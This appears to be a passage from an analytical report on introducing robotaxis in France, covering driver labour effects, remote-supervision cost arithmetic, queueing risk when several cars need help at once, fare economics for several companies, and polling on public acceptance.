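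The first French fleets would be too small to do this. VTC drivers made more than 100 million app trips in 2024, or roughly 274,000 a day. If each car made 20 trips a day, Bolt's first 33 cars would make 660, about 0.2% of the total, and a fleet of 5,000 would make 100,000, more than a third.

The change would be easier if robotaxi numbers grew gradually, because many drivers leave anyway. About 13% of drivers active on the apps in 2023, or some 7,000 people, were no longer active in 2024, and 22,500 new drivers joined. If fewer people entered the trade, robotaxis could take a good deal of work without forcing existing drivers out.

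The loss would then fall on people who would have become drivers. The Irish Times reports on a study in Sweden, where most taxi drivers were born abroad, which found that immigrants' monthly income rose by nearly 50% after they passed the taxi exam and the share claiming benefits fell by a quarter. Economists usually expect new work to replace the old, but Mounir Karadja, who co-wrote the study, called that "the optimistic take", since immigrants in many EU countries already have higher unemployment.

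There is much less evidence on fares and public transport. Wayve's passengers in London pay the same as for an ordinary Uber, so the service has not yet tested whether removing the driver lowers fares. The earnings studies do not show how many robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or the metro. The evaluators of the Greater Paris trial could find out fairly easily by asking passengers how they would have travelled without the service. If a high share would have taken the bus, that would be evidence against calling the service a complement to public transport.

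London has nearly 15,000 black cab drivers and 105,000 private-hire drivers, compared with at most 15 Wayve cars. Even so, *À Londres, des chauffeurs de taxi sont prêts à une guérilla* (Baut, 2026) reports that a Financial Times investigation in August found a tense atmosphere and open hostility to robotaxis among some taxi drivers. These drivers were reacting to what the fleet might become. French drivers, who have blocked streets over much smaller changes, may well react the same way.

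### The staff behind a driverless car

A VTC driver usually also cleans the car, charges or refuels it, takes it to the garage and waits with it after a breakdown, all without separate pay. The operator of a driverless fleet has to pay someone for each of these tasks. In Nashville, where the ride-hailing company Lyft offers Waymo vehicles through its app, human drivers are starting to clean, maintain and reposition the cars. There will be fewer of these jobs than driving jobs if the service is to save money.

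The operator also has to pay remote supervisors. At the October conference, companies asked to have one supervisor for ten vehicles instead of one for each. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a supervisor costs €35 an hour, including social contributions. The cost per vehicle-hour then falls from

35 / 1 = €35 to 35 / 10 = €3.50

If a car makes two trips an hour, supervision costs €17.50 per trip with one supervisor per car and €1.75 with one per ten cars. A VTC driver receives €17.20 for an average trip and supplies the car. A driverless car with its own full-time supervisor would therefore cost more per trip than the driver it replaced, even before counting the cost of the vehicle.

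When one supervisor oversees ten cars, manual work costs more than supervision. If each car needs an hour and a half of cleaning, charging and checks for every ten hours on the road, at €25 an hour, this work costs €3.75 per vehicle-hour. Doubling the ratio again, to one supervisor for 20 cars, would save only another €1.75 per vehicle-hour, and a quicker way to clean the seats might save as much.

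Small fleets cannot benefit fully from having each supervisor oversee more vehicles. Staffing one supervisor's desk around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year and costs about €307,000 at €35 an hour. That comes to about €102,000 per shuttle in a fleet of three and €31,000 in a fleet of ten. This helps explain the operators' complaint, reported by Kapela, that running two or three shuttles still costs as much as a service with drivers. They also blamed the price of sensors, mapping and safety validation. Wayve's software would at least reduce the mapping costs.

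### When several cars need help at once

One supervisor can look after ten cars only if they rarely need help at the same time. Suppose each car needs attention for three minutes an hour, or 5% of the time, and the cars need help independently of each other. The probability that at least two of the ten need it at a given moment is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 8.6%

If one supervisor handled ten cars, at least one car would be waiting for help for a total of about 52 minutes in a ten-hour shift, or 9% of the time. If ten supervisors shared 100 cars, the ratio would be the same, but more than ten cars would need help at once only about 1% of the time.

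The calculation doesn't hold when one cause stops many cars at once. In April 2026, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, and a power cut had stopped others around San Francisco five months earlier. If 100 cars called ten supervisors at the same time and each call took three minutes, the last car would wait 27 minutes for a supervisor, possibly while blocking an ambulance.

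More supervisors would not necessarily solve this. EU rules do not allow them to steer the cars, and they can do nothing if the fault has cut the connection. Someone would then have to travel to each car, so an operator needs recovery crews as well as supervisors.

French authorities could allow more cars per supervisor in steps, for instance two and then five, while operators recorded how often the cars requested help and how long they waited for it. The authorities would also want a rehearsal in which a large part of the fleet stopped at once, because months of smooth service would give little evidence of how operators would handle such an event.

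### One fare for three businesses

Journal Auto reports that Stellantis's condition is that the carmaker, the technology supplier and the operator all make a profit, so the fare has to be high enough for all three. The French plan has two technology suppliers, Wayve and Nvidia, so the fare might have to provide a profit for four companies.

If a robotaxi made 20 trips in a ten-hour day and earned €17.20 from each after the platform's commission, it would bring in €344. If one person supervised ten cars, supervision would cost €35 per car, and the manual work would cost another €37.50. About €270 would remain for the vehicle, electricity, insurance, repairs and profit. If each car had its own supervisor, supervision alone would cost €350 and the car would lose money.

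The car also has to be busy. At 7.5 trips a day, the current VTC average, it would earn only €129, leaving about €57 after the same staff costs. Reaching 20 trips would mean taking passengers from human drivers or attracting new passengers with lower fares. At 20 trips, earning 10% less per trip would cost €34 a day, almost as much as the shared supervision. Stellantis's condition and the minister's promise of a complement are therefore in tension, at least in central Paris, where the easiest way to fill the cars is to win over people who already take a VTC.

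### What the public was asked

The October Harris Interactive poll gives the government some support. OKDiario, citing the ministry, reported that nearly two in three respondents would use fully automated public transport. If the sample was about as large as the 1,024 adults in an earlier ministry survey, DGITM (2024), the random error would be around three percentage points, so the majority is probably real.

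However, public transport differs from a robotaxi. Several Paris metro lines already run without drivers, and some people may have had those in mind. Someone happy to board a driverless train with 200 others may feel differently about getting into an empty car at midnight. The reported result also doesn't show what people would pay, whether they would choose a human driver at the same price, or how they would weigh convenience against drivers' jobs.

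A better measure of demand would be the share of Uber's London customers who turn down a Wayve car for a conventional one. It would show how many people prefer a human driver at no extra cost, although Wayve's cars still have a person in the driver's seat. Uber does not appear to have published this figure.
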